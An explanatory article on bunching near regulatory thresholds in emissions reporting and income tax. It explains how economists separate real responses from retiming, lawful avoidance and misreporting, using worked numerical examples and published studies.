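# Misreporting and real behavior change near regulatory thresholds

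## Thresholds and the quantities reported against them

Many laws set a *threshold*, a level of some measured quantity (tons, employees, dollars) at which a rule, a tax rate or a duty changes. A factory in the United States generally has to report its greenhouse gas emissions once they pass 25,000 metric tons a year. French employers take on extra duties under labor law when they reach fifty employees, and taxpayers in most countries owe a higher rate on income above the top of a bracket.

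People and firms near a threshold have a reason to land on its more favorable side. When researchers plot the reported figures, they often find a cluster just short of the threshold, which can have different causes. A factory may have burned less fuel, or it may have burned the same amount and reported less. Lawful maneuvers, such as shifting an activity into the next year or relabeling it, fall between these two.

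### Why rules have thresholds

Regulators usually defend thresholds on grounds of cost. A firm needs roughly the same meter, trained employee and paperwork whether it emits 5,000 tons or 500,000, so the expense per ton is highest for the smallest firms. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, finds that environmental, labor, securities and other laws exempt small firms throughout the world, and notes that defenders of these exemptions often appeal to such economies of scale. Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, tabulate many environmental thresholds, measured in tons of emissions (25,000 for the European carbon market), customers served (10,000 for some American drinking-water rules) and the size of a livestock operation.

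*Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009) explains why the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose 25,000 tons as the threshold for greenhouse gas reports. The agency compared thresholds of 1,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 100,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, a unit that converts every greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. A threshold of 25,000 tons would cover about 85 percent of national emissions. Lowering it to 10,000 would roughly double the number of reporters but add only one percent to the emissions covered. Lowering it to 1,000 would multiply the reporters about tenfold and draw in tens of thousands of small businesses that together emit less than a tenth of the national total. Raising it to 100,000 would leave large gaps in the data for some industries.

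EPA also observed that most of the affected facilities emitted well above or well below 25,000 tons. A plant that emits 300,000 tons has no cheap way to get below the threshold. Only plants already close to it have much to gain from a small reduction, whether real or misreported.

Kaplow points out that exempt firms can cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because business moves to them. He cites evidence from Becker and Henderson (2000) that American production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this shift worsened air quality. He also reports that firms have stayed small to escape stricter disclosure rules in securities law, and that these exempt firms kept poorer accounts than firms only moderately larger.

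### Why regulators rely on reported figures

Very often, the regulated party measures the quantity. The *reported quantity* is the number that a person, firm or government submits, such as the tonnage in a factory's annual emissions report, and it may differ from the true quantity. Regulators accept self-reporting mostly for practical reasons. The factory already has the fuel bills, flow meters and production logs. A government that measured everything itself would need instruments and inspectors at thousands of sites.

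In 2009, EPA considered three options: accept each company's signed figure without checking it, require every company to hire an independent verifier, or check the signed figures itself. Some companies favored no checks, arguing that a named representative who has to sign will take care to get the number right. EPA answered that unchecked data would be less consistent and less accurate, and so less useful for climate policy. It rejected independent verifiers because every facility would have had to pay for one each year and the extra step could delay the data by three to six months. EPA would also have had to accredit the verifiers and screen them for conflicts of interest.

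A company certifies its own figure. Software compares the figure with the facility's earlier filings and with those of similar facilities, and EPA follows up on anomalies, sometimes with a visit, though it did not expect to visit every facility every year. This check should catch a plant whose reported emissions suddenly halve, but it may miss a drop of four percent.

A reported figure can also be arguable without anyone lying. Facilities calculate their emissions by methods set by regulation. According to EPA's *What is the GHGRP?*, a public guide to the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, they can generally choose among several methods and may switch from year to year if they meet the conditions for the method they pick. Suppose one permitted method puts a plant at 24,600 tons and another at 25,300. The manager can choose the lower figure and stay within the rules.

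The program may not last in its current form. In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 categories of facilities and suppliers (EPA 2026, fact sheet). In October 2026, the agency moved the deadline for 2025 data to March 10, 2027, while it reconsiders the rule (EPA 2026).

### Kinks, notches and bunching

The gain from staying under a threshold depends on what changes there. A *kink* is a threshold where the rate on each further unit changes. An ordinary tax bracket is a kink. If the rate goes from 20 to 40 percent at $50,000, a person who earns one dollar more pays 40 cents on that dollar instead of 20. A *notch* is a threshold where crossing brings a cost or obligation all at once. An example would be a tax of 20 percent on the whole income of anyone who earns up to $50,000, and 25 percent on the whole income of anyone who earns more. Earning one dollar over $50,000 would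 raise the bill from $10,000 to about $12,500, and the taxpayer would have to earn $53,333 to take home as much as someone who earns exactly $50,000. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction between a jump in the marginal tax rate and a jump in the tax itself.

Reporting duties are notches, meaning that the entire duty applies once a quantity crosses the threshold. A factory that goes from 24,999 tons to 25,001 must have a monitoring plan, file an annual report and keep three years of records. A rule that requires a developer to notify a regulator of any artificial intelligence model trained with more than a set amount of computation has the same form.

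Suppose a bar chart sorts several thousand plants by reported emissions, with each bar a thousand tons wide. With no rule at 25,000 tons, the bars would get gradually shorter from left to right because small plants outnumber large ones. If a costly duty begins at 25,000 tons, the bar for 24,000 to 25,000 tons rises well above its neighbors, the next few bars to the right shrink, and the old slope resumes farther out. At a kink, the excess tends to be smaller, and there is generally no dip beyond it, because no plant faces a sudden loss from being slightly over.

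*Bunching* means that more reports lie close to a threshold, on its favorable side, than would without the rule. Suppose 100 plants report between 24,000 and 25,000 tons, and the rest of the chart suggests that 60 would have done so without the rule. The bunching is the surplus of 40 plants, which economists call the excess mass.

Ozaltun and colleagues found such a pattern in American air-pollution permits. The Clean Air Act treats a plant as a "major source", with tighter standards and closer enforcement, once its potential to emit a pollutant reaches 100 tons a year, or less in some heavily polluted areas. Across 46,348 facilities in nine states, they found substantial bunching below these thresholds. In the model they fitted to the permits, the smallest plant to become a major source has the potential to emit about 124 tons a year, which leaves a gap between 100 and 124.

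Ozaltun and colleagues conclude that many large firms shrink to avoid regulation. But potential to emit is a calculated figure, which engineers work out unit by unit from a plant's design, pollution controls and permitted hours. The researchers call it "hard, not impossible to manipulate strategically", so they also compare it with the plants' actual emissions.

Kaplow's theoretical model produces a similar cluster of firms at the exempt level of output. The most efficient firms produce more than the exempt amount and accept regulation, the least efficient would have stayed below it anyway, and those in between hold their output down to the exempt level. Kaplow assumes that the government can see each firm's output, so a firm can join the cluster only by actually producing less. Without that assumption, a firm could also join by reporting less output than it produced.

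### Ten factories near the line

Suppose ten factories each emit about 25,000 tons a year. All ten must report their emissions, whatever the amount, and any factory that reports more than 25,000 tons pays a yearly charge. The actual US program differs on both points. Most plants below that threshold file nothing, although a plant already in the program must keep filing until it has stayed under 25,000 tons for five straight years or under 15,000 for three. The program itself imposes no charge. Congress created a methane fee with a 25,000-ton threshold, but according to EPA, a July 2025 law postponed it to emissions from 2034 onward.

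Without the charge, six of the ten factories would each emit 26,000 tons. Once the charge applies, C, D and E run fewer shifts and burn less fuel, which cuts their emissions to 24,800 tons each. F, G and H run as before but understate their fuel use in the emissions calculation so that the result is 24,800 tons. The other four factories do not respond to the charge.

| Factory | Emissions without the charge (tons) | Emissions with the charge (tons) | Reported figure (tons) |
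|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| B | 23,500 | 23,500 | 23,500 |
| C, D, E (each) | 26,000 | 24,800 | 24,800 |
| F, G, H (each) | 26,000 | 26,000 | 24,800 |
| I | 27,500 | 27,500 | 27,500 |
| J | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| **All ten** | **258,000** | **254,400** | **250,800** |

The public sees only the last column, where C and F have the same entry. Even an analyst who knew that the ten factories would have emitted 258,000 tons without the charge would subtract the reported total and conclude that the charge cut emissions by 7,200 tons. The real cut is 3,600 tons. The published column would be the same if all six factories had cut production, for a real cut of 7,200 tons, or if all six had altered their figures, for a real cut of zero.

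### Why the difference matters

A real response changes the harm that the rule is meant to reduce, while misreporting leaves it in place. F, G and H together emit 3,600 tons that aren't counted in any total.

Even a real response can be unwelcome. A firm that shrinks to stay exempt makes fewer units, but each one does more damage than a regulated firm's would, because the firm avoids the controls that would have cleaned up its production. Kaplow shows that the net effect can go either way, and that the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong. This argument is about how much firms should produce, and it assumes that they actually produced less.

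The remedy also depends on the answer. If plants are holding back production to stay under a threshold, a regulator might move the threshold or replace the jump in cost with a gradual increase. If they are falsifying figures, moving the threshold will probably just shift the false figures, and the money would be better spent on inspections.

False figures also mislead people who use the data for other purposes. EPA set up its program to gather data for designing climate policy, and it offers the results to states, cities and communities that want to find the large emitters in their area. An official who believed the ten-factory file would conclude that a modest charge cuts emissions twice as much as it does, and might set the next charge too low.

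Tax research runs a similar risk. As Anagol and colleagues explain, economists use the size of the pile at a tax kink to estimate the elasticity of taxable income, which is roughly the percentage by which declared income rises when people keep one percent more of each additional dollar. Economists use that estimate in forecasts and in calculating the best top tax rate. A pile of a given size yields the same elasticity whether the people in it worked fewer hours or left out cash earnings, but more audits would shrink the pile only in the second case.

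Anyone calculating how much the ten factories' carbon dioxide emissions fell can use the figures for A, B, I and J as they stand. The other six factories all reported 24,800, but only three of those figures are true, and identifying them requires further information.

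## Real change, retiming, avoidance and misreporting

A plant can lower the number in its annual report in four ways. A *real response* is a change in the underlying activity, such as burning less fuel. *Retiming* moves the activity, or the recording of it, to another period without changing the total. *Avoidance* is a lawful rearrangement or relabeling that lowers the reported quantity but not the activity. *Misreporting*, which tax researchers call evasion, means submitting a false figure or unlawfully leaving out a true one.

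### One factory, four responses

One of the factories from the earlier example would emit 26,000 tons a year and owes a yearly charge if it reports more than 25,000. Its manager wants to report 24,800.

She could run fewer shifts in both years, which would be a real response. Or she could postpone a December production run to January, which would move 1,200 tons into next year. Next year's figure would then rise to 27,200, but the factory would have paid next year's charge anyway, so retiming saves it one of the two charges.

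If the rule counts each company separately, she could sell the boiler house, which emits 1,200 tons, to a new company that sells the steam back to the factory. Total emissions would stay the same, but the factory's report would be correct under the rule, and the boiler company would be too small to owe anything. Finally, she could leave some fuel bills out of the emissions calculation.

| Response | True emissions from the site, this year and next (tons) | Factory's reports, this year and next (tons) | Lawful? |
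|---|---|---|---|
| Real: fewer shifts | 24,800 and 24,800 | 24,800 and 24,800 | Yes |
| Retiming: December run moved to January | 24,800 and 27,200 | 24,800 and 27,200 | Yes |
| Avoidance: boiler house sold | 26,000 and 26,000 | 24,800 and 24,800 | Yes |
| Misreporting: fuel bills left out | 26,000 and 26,000 | 24,800 and 24,800 | No |

Only the real response lowers the two-year total of 52,000 tons.

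### Slemrod's hierarchy

The best-known ranking of such responses comes from research on income tax by Joel Slemrod, an economist at the University of Michigan. Slemrod (1992) argued in *Do Taxes Matter?* that economists had looked too narrowly at whether taxes make people work or save less. A tax also gives people reasons to change the date of a sale, recast a business in another legal form or misstate their income. Kopczuk (2025) recounts in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity* that by 1995 Slemrod had sorted the responses into three tiers: real behavior, avoidance and retiming. In *Tax Systems*, Slemrod (2002) ranks timing as the most responsive, followed by income shifting and other financial or "renaming" responses, and then by labor supply, saving and investment.

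Much of the evidence comes from the US Tax Reform Act of 1986. The act cut the top personal income tax rate from 50 percent to 28 percent by 1988 and the basic corporate rate from 46 percent to 34. It also raised the top rate on long-term capital gains, which are profits from selling assets such as shares, from 20 percent to 28, starting in January 1987. Owners owe this tax only when they sell, so they can choose the year. Someone with a gain of $1 million saved $80,000 by selling in December 1986 instead of a month later. *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s* (Slemrod 1996) reports that realized gains were 96.3 percent higher in 1986 than in 1985.

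That surge is weak evidence of how people respond to a permanent tax rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2019) treats it as compelling evidence of a large temporary response, and puts the permanent response well below what economists believed around 1990. Many earlier studies had probably conflated the two responses, because people with variable incomes tend to sell assets in years when their tax rate is low.

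Companies that expected a tax rate cut deferred income until the rate fell. Scholes, Wilson and Wolfson (1992), in *Firms' Responses to Anticipated Reductions in Tax Rates*, estimated that 812 firms saved about $500,000 each by deferring sales. At a gross margin of one third, those savings imply nearly $20 billion of deferred sales in total.

Changing a business's legal form is an example of the middle tier. An ordinary American corporation pays corporate tax on its profit, while an S corporation generally pays none and its owners report the profit on their personal returns. By 1988 the top personal rate was below the corporate rate for the first time in the history of the federal income tax, and owners switched. Corporations filed 375,000 requests for S status in the first half of 1987, against about 150,000 per half-year between 1983 and 1986. S corporations filed 22 percent of all corporate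 returns in 1985 and 42 percent in 1990, and their net income rose from $8.3 billion in 1986 to $32.3 billion in 1990. A bakery that converts sells the same bread as before, but its profit moves from the corporate tax statistics to the personal ones.

Other parts of the act contributed along with the rate changes. Slemrod notes that it also tightened the minimum tax on ordinary corporations and ended a rule that had let them escape one of two layers of tax when they sold assets. In a published comment on his paper, the economist Don Fullerton went further, arguing that responses to changes in tax rates "pale in comparison" with responses to changes in the structure of the tax.

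Changes in real activity are harder to detect, partly because tax returns don't record hours worked. Between 1984 and 1990, the yearly reported income of the top 0.5 percent of taxpayers rose by $137.5 billion in 1990 dollars, and wages and salaries made up $57 billion of the increase. Some of these people may have worked more. But a doctor who owned a small corporation no longer had a tax reason to take a low salary and leave the rest in the company, and an executive had less reason to prefer untaxed perks to cash. Slemrod concedes that he has not fully explained the rise in top salaries.

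The clearest real response came from married women. Slemrod cites Nada Eissa's finding that wives with sharp cuts in their marginal rates increased their labor supply relative to other married women. *Behavioral Responses to Tax Rates*, another study of the 1986 reform, also found that married women's labor supply responded substantially to taxes. Slemrod accepts the finding but doubts that it applies to other high earners, because married women's labor supply responds more than any other group's. The evidence for the bottom of the hierarchy is therefore thinner than the evidence for the top.

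A single unusual taxpayer can also distort the results. Slemrod examined the tax returns behind Harvard economist Martin Feldstein's widely cited estimate that taxable income responds strongly to tax rates. The top group had only 57 couples. One taxpayer, whose S-corporation income rose from about $5,000 to over $3 million in three years, accounted for nearly half of the group's growth in partnership and S-corporation income. That taxpayer may have built a very successful small company or held shares in a large one that changed its legal form.

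Part of the apparent rise in top incomes came from a change in the definition of income rather than from taxpayers' responses. The 1986 law counted all of a long-term capital gain as income, while the old law had counted 40 percent. Using each year's own definition, the top 0.5 percent's share of income rose by 3.4 percentage points between 1984 and 1990. Using the 1990 definition for both years, it rose by 1.9 points.

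### What ranks the responses

Misreporting has no fixed place in the hierarchy, and Slemrod discusses evasion separately. He and Shlomo Yitzhaki analyzed avoidance, evasion and working less in the same terms, as ways to lower a tax bill at some cost to the taxpayer. Kopczuk explains how taxpayers choose among these methods. If the tax rate is 40 percent, reducing taxable income by one dollar saves 40 cents. A taxpayer will use any method as long as removing the next dollar costs less than 40 cents, so the methods whose costs stay low get the most use.

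For working less, the cost is the lost pay, minus the value of the free time. For avoidance it is mostly advisers' fees and inconvenience. For evasion it depends on the chance of detection and the penalty. Chetty (2008), in *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?*, writes the expected cost of hiding an amount *e* as

*p*(*e*) × [*t* × *e* + *F*(*e*)],

where *p* is the probability that an audit catches the taxpayer, *t* is the tax rate and *F* is the fine. Both *p* and *F* can rise with *e*, since a large omission is easier to spot. Someone who hides $10,000 at a 40 percent rate saves $4,000. If the chance of being caught is 5 percent and the fine equals the unpaid tax, the expected cost is 5 percent of $8,000, or $400. If the employer has already told the tax authority about the income and the chance is 90 percent, the expected cost is $7,200.

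The factory's manager faces a slightly different choice, because she gains nothing until she gets under the threshold. She compares the total cost of each route with the charge, say $50,000 a year. Postponing the December run costs $5,000 in late deliveries. The boiler company costs $20,000 a year in legal and accounting fees. Leaving out fuel bills carries a 10 percent chance of paying the charge plus a $200,000 penalty, an expected cost of $25,000. Fewer shifts cost $30,000 in lost profit. With these figures she will retime when she can and cut shifts last, as in Slemrod's ranking.

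Small changes in the facts reorder the list:

- **Weak records.** If no one keeps independent fuel records and the chance of detection is 1 percent, the expected cost of the false report falls to $2,500, and misreporting becomes the cheapest route.
- **Strong records or high penalties.** If the fuel supplier sends copies of its invoices to the regulator and the chance of detection rises to 80 percent, the expected cost is $200,000, four times the charge. A penalty of $2 million would have about the same effect with the chance still at 10 percent.
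- **Output that is easy to adjust.** If the factory can buy in a part that it used to make, for an extra $3,000 a year, its own emissions really do fall, and this becomes the cheapest route. (The supplier's emissions may rise.)

Kaplow's model of exempt firms, in which the government sees every firm's output, is an extreme version of strong records.

People may also substitute one route for another. Slemrod asks why anyone would save less because of the estate tax if avoiding it is easy. If the regulator bans the boiler-house arrangement, the manager may turn to the false report, which costs her only $5,000 more, before she cuts any shifts. Slemrod's main lesson for policy is that governments can change how much people avoid and evade taxes by rewriting rules or enforcing them harder, but have much less control over how people value their free time. An estimate of how strongly reports respond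 to a tax therefore partly measures how well the government enforces it.

### Hard cases

**Choosing the most favorable lawful method.** A plant that reports the lower of two permitted estimates is practicing avoidance. The lower figure may be the more accurate one, but always choosing it biases reports downward. Suppose each method is equally likely to be 3 percent too high or 3 percent too low, independently of the other, so each is right on average. If a manager always picks the lower result, her figure is too high only when both methods err upward, which happens one time in four. Her reports are therefore 1.5 percent too low on average, or 375 tons at a true level of 25,000. She is misreporting if she enters a false fuel quantity or uses a method whose conditions the plant doesn't meet.

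An operator can lower a plant's reported emissions by not measuring on bad days. Suppose a plant emits 60 tons on each of 300 ordinary days and 120 tons on each of 65 bad days, for a total of 25,800 tons. The operator switches the monitor off on 30 of the bad days, and the annual figure fills each gap with the average of the measured days. The reported total is then about 24,190 tons, although every reading is accurate. If the rule requires continuous measurement, this is misreporting, because the operator has unlawfully left out true figures. If the rule lets operators choose their measuring days, it is avoidance. A monitor that really broke down on those days would leave the same record, so proving that an operator skipped monitoring usually takes a second measurement.

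**Cutting activity only while someone is measuring.** Suppose an inspector measures a chimney's emissions on one announced day and multiplies by 365 to estimate the annual total. The manager idles the dirtiest production line that day and makes up the work during the rest of the week. This is retiming, because the reading is accurate and annual emissions haven't changed. But the annual estimate is as wrong as if she had invented the same reading. Whether she broke the law depends on whether the test rules require normal operation.

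Retiming is lawful when the event itself moves. When only the recorded date moves, it may be lawful bookkeeping or a false entry. Slemrod describes how deaths in the United States shifted slightly around changes in the estate tax, in the direction that saved heirs money. Some people may have managed to stay alive a little longer, but he cautions that in some cases only the reported date of death may have changed.

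Companies sometimes make real investments, such as building factories, to report profit where it is taxed less. For many years, the American and Puerto Rican governments collected almost no tax on the profits of American companies' affiliates in Puerto Rico. Slemrod reports an estimate that the chance to shift income there was the predominant reason for American investment on the island.

Legal tax avoidance and illegal evasion can also be hard to tell apart. Chetty gives the example of someone who declares a car or a trip as a business expense, which may be legal, illegal or arguable depending on how much of the use was business. He groups avoidance and evasion together as "sheltering" because the distinction doesn't affect his calculation. It still matters a great deal to an auditor, who can penalize a false figure but can only ask for a rule change when the figure is lawful.

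### Feldstein's argument and Chetty's reply

According to one influential argument, there is no need to separate these responses for an income tax. At a 40 percent rate, the government loses 40 cents in revenue for every dollar that disappears from tax returns, whatever the reason.

Feldstein (1999), in *Tax Avoidance and the Deadweight Loss of the Income Tax*, extended the argument to a tax's *deadweight loss*, the harm it does to taxpayers beyond the money it collects. Suppose an employer can pay a worker one more dollar in cash, of which she keeps 60 cents, or spend the dollar on a nicer office. She will take the office even if it is worth only 61 cents to her, so nearly 40 cents of value goes to waste. Now suppose that she could earn another dollar by working longer, but turns it down because she values the free time at 61 cents. Her employer loses work worth a dollar, she gains 61 cents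 of leisure, and the waste is the same. Feldstein concluded that the fall in taxable income captures the whole loss, however people bring it about. His approximation is

deadweight loss = ½ × *t*² ÷ (1 − *t*) × elasticity of taxable income × taxable income.

With a 40 percent tax rate, $100,000 of taxable income and his elasticity of 1.04, the loss is about $13,900, or 35 percent of the $40,000 in tax. For the actual US income tax, he estimated a loss of up to 30 percent of revenue. The traditional method, which counted only changes in labor supply, gave about 2.5 percent.

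Feldstein excluded illegal evasion and changes in timing from this analysis, though later writers often applied his result to evasion. Slemrod and Yitzhaki wrote that the result generalizes to avoidance and evasion, provided no one else gains or loses from the taxpayer's choice.

Chetty examined cases where the private cost of evading or avoiding tax differs from the cost to society. A tax evader who fears a fine bears a real private cost, but the fine goes to the government, so society loses nothing. When an executive takes a better office instead of cash, colleagues and the executive's successor also benefit. Only the part of the private cost that uses up resources, such as lawyers' time or the inconvenience of dealing in cash, is a loss to society.

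In Chetty's formula, the deadweight loss depends on a weighted average of the elasticity of taxable income and the elasticity of total earned income, which changes only when people really earn less. The weight on the taxable income elasticity is resource costs as a share of the total cost of hiding the last dollar. Suppose that at a 40 percent tax rate, hiding that dollar costs the evader 4 cents in resources and 36 cents in expected fines, so the weight is one tenth. If the elasticity of taxable income is 1 and that of earned income is 0.1, the weighted average is 0.19. When hidden income is a small part of the total, the deadweight loss is about a fifth of what Feldstein's formula gives.

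The one-tenth weight is invented, but Chetty's rough estimates suggest that it is not far-fetched for some kinds of evasion. Businesses pay card companies 2 to 4 percent per transaction, which indicates what dealing in cash costs them. Offshore banks charged about 0.2 percent of a $1 million balance. Both figures leave out risk and legal fees. By contrast, someone who buys too large a house for the tax deduction wastes the full 40 cents on the last dollar, so Feldstein's formula is right for that case. The published version of *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?* adds that some people overestimate the costs of evasion and avoidance, which also breaks the link between the tax rate and the waste.

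Chetty doesn't dispute that governments need the elasticity of taxable income to forecast revenue and set rates. But even for those purposes, looking at a single tax base can mislead. If a company earning $1 million becomes an S corporation, personal tax receipts rise by $280,000 at a 28 percent rate, while corporate receipts fall by $340,000 at 34 percent. The government loses $60,000, before counting any tax on dividends, but a study of personal returns alone would record a $280,000 gain. Retiming causes the same problem across years. Kopczuk therefore suggests measuring the present value of revenue from all taxes, and considers the neglect of shifting between taxes the biggest weakness of research on taxable income.

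Feldstein's argument doesn't apply to a pollution charge, because underreporting emissions costs the government as much revenue as cutting them but doesn't reduce pollution.

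## What theory predicts for true and false reports

The usual method of estimating the elasticity of taxable income from bunching in reported incomes near a threshold assumes that people choose how much to earn, but the same bunching can appear if they choose only how much to report.

### The estimate at a kink

In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (1999) derives the usual formula by comparing the tax system with an imaginary one that has no threshold. Suppose the tax on each additional dollar of income is 20 percent up to $50,000 and 30 percent above it. The *counterfactual distribution* is the distribution of incomes people would report if the 20 percent rate applied at every income.

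Now the 30 percent rate takes effect above $50,000. People who would have earned less than that don't change how much they work. Someone who would have earned $80,000 works a little less and still earns far more than $50,000. Someone who would have earned $50,300 also cuts back, but only to $50,000, because below that she would keep 80 cents of each additional dollar, which is enough to make the work worthwhile for her. Everyone who would have earned slightly more than $50,000 therefore ends up earning exactly $50,000.

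The width of that stretch, *w*, depends on the elasticity, *e*. If the tax rate goes from *t*₁ to *t*₂ at a threshold *K*, Saez's model gives

*e* = ln(1 + *w* ÷ *K*) ÷ ln[(1 − *t*₁) ÷ (1 − *t*₂)].

The excess mass, or surplus of reports near the threshold, gives the width of the income range those extra reports came from. Suppose there would be 200 taxpayers in every $1,000 of income without the threshold, and the chart shows 200 extra around $50,000. Those 200 must have come from a range $1,000 wide. The elasticity is then ln(1.02) ÷ ln(0.80 ÷ 0.70), or 0.0198 ÷ 0.1335, which is about 0.15.

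Nobody can observe the counterfactual distribution, so researchers estimate it from reports farther from the threshold. Lu, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting*, credit the standard procedure to Chetty and co-authors, who published it in 2011. The analyst counts reports in narrow bins of income and marks off a window around the threshold where responses may have distorted the counts. She fits a smooth curve to the bins outside the window and extends it across the gap. The curve is a polynomial,

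predicted count = *b*₀ + *b*₁*z* + *b*₂*z*² + *b*₃*z*³ + …,

where *z* is the income in each bin and every added power lets the curve bend more. Suppose it predicts 200 taxpayers in each of the four $1,000 bins from $48,000 to $52,000, and the actual counts are 240, 300, 260 and 200. The total is 1,000 instead of 800, so the excess mass is 200.

The fit is flawed above the threshold because the higher rate has lowered the incomes of everyone there, including people far from the pile. With an elasticity of 0.15, a person who would have earned $102,000 earns about $100,000. Chetty and co-authors adjust the curve so that it includes as many people as the actual chart. Lu and colleagues argue that this can still leave a bias, because incomes fall by a constant percentage and therefore by a different dollar amount at each income level. Their method moves everyone's income back up by that percentage.

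### The empty range above a notch

At a notch, theory predicts a gap in reports on one side of the threshold as well as a pile on the other. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) developed the method for analyzing notches with Pakistani income tax records from 2006 to 2008. Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at a single rate, which went up at each bracket.

In the earlier example of a notch, the tax on the whole income rises from 20 to 25 percent at $50,000. A person who earns $52,000 keeps $39,000, but she would keep $40,000 and have more free time if she earned $50,000. The gap arises because no one who can adjust freely would choose an income between $50,000 and $53,333, however much or little she likes to work. People who respond strongly to taxes also avoid incomes somewhat above $53,333.

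Real data do show people in this range. Kleven and Waseem estimate that about 90 percent of the Pakistani wage earners there, and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed, did not respond to the notch. They attribute this to frictions such as the cost of changing jobs, inattention and ignorance of the tax rules. People who had filed returns before were less likely to be in the range.

The share of people who stay in the range just above a notch measures frictions directly. A kink offers no such measure, so a strong response mostly blocked by frictions can produce the same pile there as a weak response without frictions. Suppose that 60 percent of people stay in the $3,333 range above the notch, and that the pile below it would fill $2,000 of the counterfactual distribution. Only 40 percent were free to respond, so the full response is $2,000 ÷ 0.4, or $5,000. In Kleven and Waseem's model this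 implies an elasticity of only about 0.03, because even people with an elasticity of zero would come down from anywhere in the first $3,333. Kleven and Waseem found elasticities of about 0.1 to 0.3 for self-employed Pakistanis, which they consider small given the size of the piles.

But a gap in the reports can appear even if nobody earned less. A shopkeeper who earns $52,000 and reports $50,000 saves $3,000 in tax, and his report is missing from the range just as it would be if he had closed the shop for a week and earned only $50,000.

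### The same pile with no real response

Suppose now that nobody changes how much they earn, and that each person's report is the true amount minus whatever he or she conceals. The cost of hiding one more dollar rises with the amount already hidden. Let it be

0.20 + 0.10 × (amount hidden ÷ $1,000).

The first dollar costs 20 cents to hide, so people who pay 20 percent tax gain nothing by hiding it. People who pay 30 percent hide up to $1,000, where hiding another dollar would cost 30 cents. Hiding $1,000 costs them $250 and saves $300 in tax. A person with a true income of $50,400 hides only $400, because hiding another dollar would cost her 24 cents and save her 20 cents in tax.

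| Income without the 30% rate | People earn less: true income | People earn less: report | People conceal: true income | People conceal: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $49,500 | $49,500 | $49,500 | $49,500 | $49,500 |
| $50,400 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,400 | $50,000 |
| $51,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $51,000 | $50,000 |
| $53,000 | $51,961 | $51,961 | $53,000 | $52,000 |

Either way, everyone originally between $50,000 and $51,000 reports $50,000. The analyst finds an excess mass of 200 taxpayers and an elasticity of 0.15. That elasticity is correct for reported income in both cases, but the elasticity of earnings is 0.15 if taxpayers actually earn less and zero if they only hide income. The two sets of reports differ slightly at higher incomes, because earnings fall by a constant percentage while the amount hidden is a flat $1,000. This difference would disappear if the cost of concealment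 depended on the share of income hidden.

If stricter audits made the cost of hiding another dollar rise by 20 cents for every $1,000 hidden, instead of 10 cents, people would hide only $500, and the estimated elasticity would fall to about 0.07.

Some actual piles fit the concealment model. The published version of Saez's paper, *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010), reports clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion can account for it. Other piles have mixed causes. Aghion, Gravoueille and Lequien studied French self-employed workers who bunch just below the income limits for simplified tax regimes. They attribute the bunching partly to evasion and partly to a dislike of paperwork, and estimate that avoiding the paperwork is worth 49 to 495 euros a year to each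 worker.

### The argument from precision

Real and false responses can produce clusters of the same size near a threshold, but the clusters may differ in shape. Most people can't control their income to the dollar, because it varies with bonuses, dividends and slow months. In Saez's 1999 model, each person chooses a planned income, and their actual income differs from it by a random amount.

Chance spreads out the pile in two ways. Suppose the random amount has a standard deviation of $2,000. Someone who plans to earn $48,000 has a 16 percent chance of ending up above $50,000, so she expects to pay 21.6 percent on a further dollar. Someone who plans to earn exactly $50,000 expects to pay 25 percent. Because the expected rate rises gradually, people's plans cluster only loosely around the threshold, and their actual incomes then scatter around those plans. Saez's simulations produced a hump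 with about twice the variance of the random amount, or a standard deviation of about $2,800 in this example.

Saez looked for exact spikes in about 100,000 American tax returns a year from 1979 to 1994 and found none, even with very narrow bins. He concluded that few taxpayers had nearly perfect control of their taxable income. He found a hump at the point where income tax began, but little or nothing where higher brackets began. Taxpayers who itemized their deductions, such as medical expenses, bunched more than those who took the standard amount. That fits the idea that people bunch precisely by using the parts of a return they control, though a deduction can be false, well timed or real.

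Someone who misreports her income can choose the exact figure, because she fills in the form after the year is over. Someone who changes how much she works has less control over the result. False reports should therefore produce a sharp break in the distribution at the threshold, while real changes in effort should produce a diffuse hump around it. *Buenas Notches*, an article on notches in tax systems, cites an early use of this reasoning. In 1985 Slemrod found bunching within the narrow brackets of the US tax table and argued that it was a sign of evasion. Few people can adjust a year's work precisely enough to cause such bunching, but it is easy to overstate a deduction by a few dollars.

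Pollution is partly random too, since it varies with the weather, fuel quality and breakdowns. Suppose a factory pays a charge if it emits more than 25,000 tons a year, and its annual total varies around the planned amount with a standard deviation of 800 tons. If it plans for 24,800 tons, it has a 40 percent chance of going over. Planning for 24,000 reduces that chance to 11 percent. The totals of factories that really cut their emissions should therefore be spread widely, mostly below the threshold but with some above it, whereas factories that invent their figures can all report a total just below it, such as 24,990 tons.

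#### Sharp breaks from honest reports

The argument fails when people can control the true quantity exactly. A French employer who wants to avoid the duties that begin at fifty employees can stop hiring at forty-nine, so even a chart of accurate headcounts would show a sharp drop in the number of firms at fifty. Similarly, the owner of a plant that could emit 130 tons a year running around the clock can accept a legal cap on operating hours that lowers its potential emissions to 99 tons. Permit data don't show whether the plant obeys the cap.

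People can also influence a random quantity if they can watch the running total. A factory whose meter reaches 24,900 tons on December 20 can shut down until January. Lu and colleagues found similar behavior in a Chinese health insurance scheme in which patients paid half of their costs up to an annual limit and all costs above it. Spending bunched at the limit, and patients visited the hospital less often once they had to pay the full cost.

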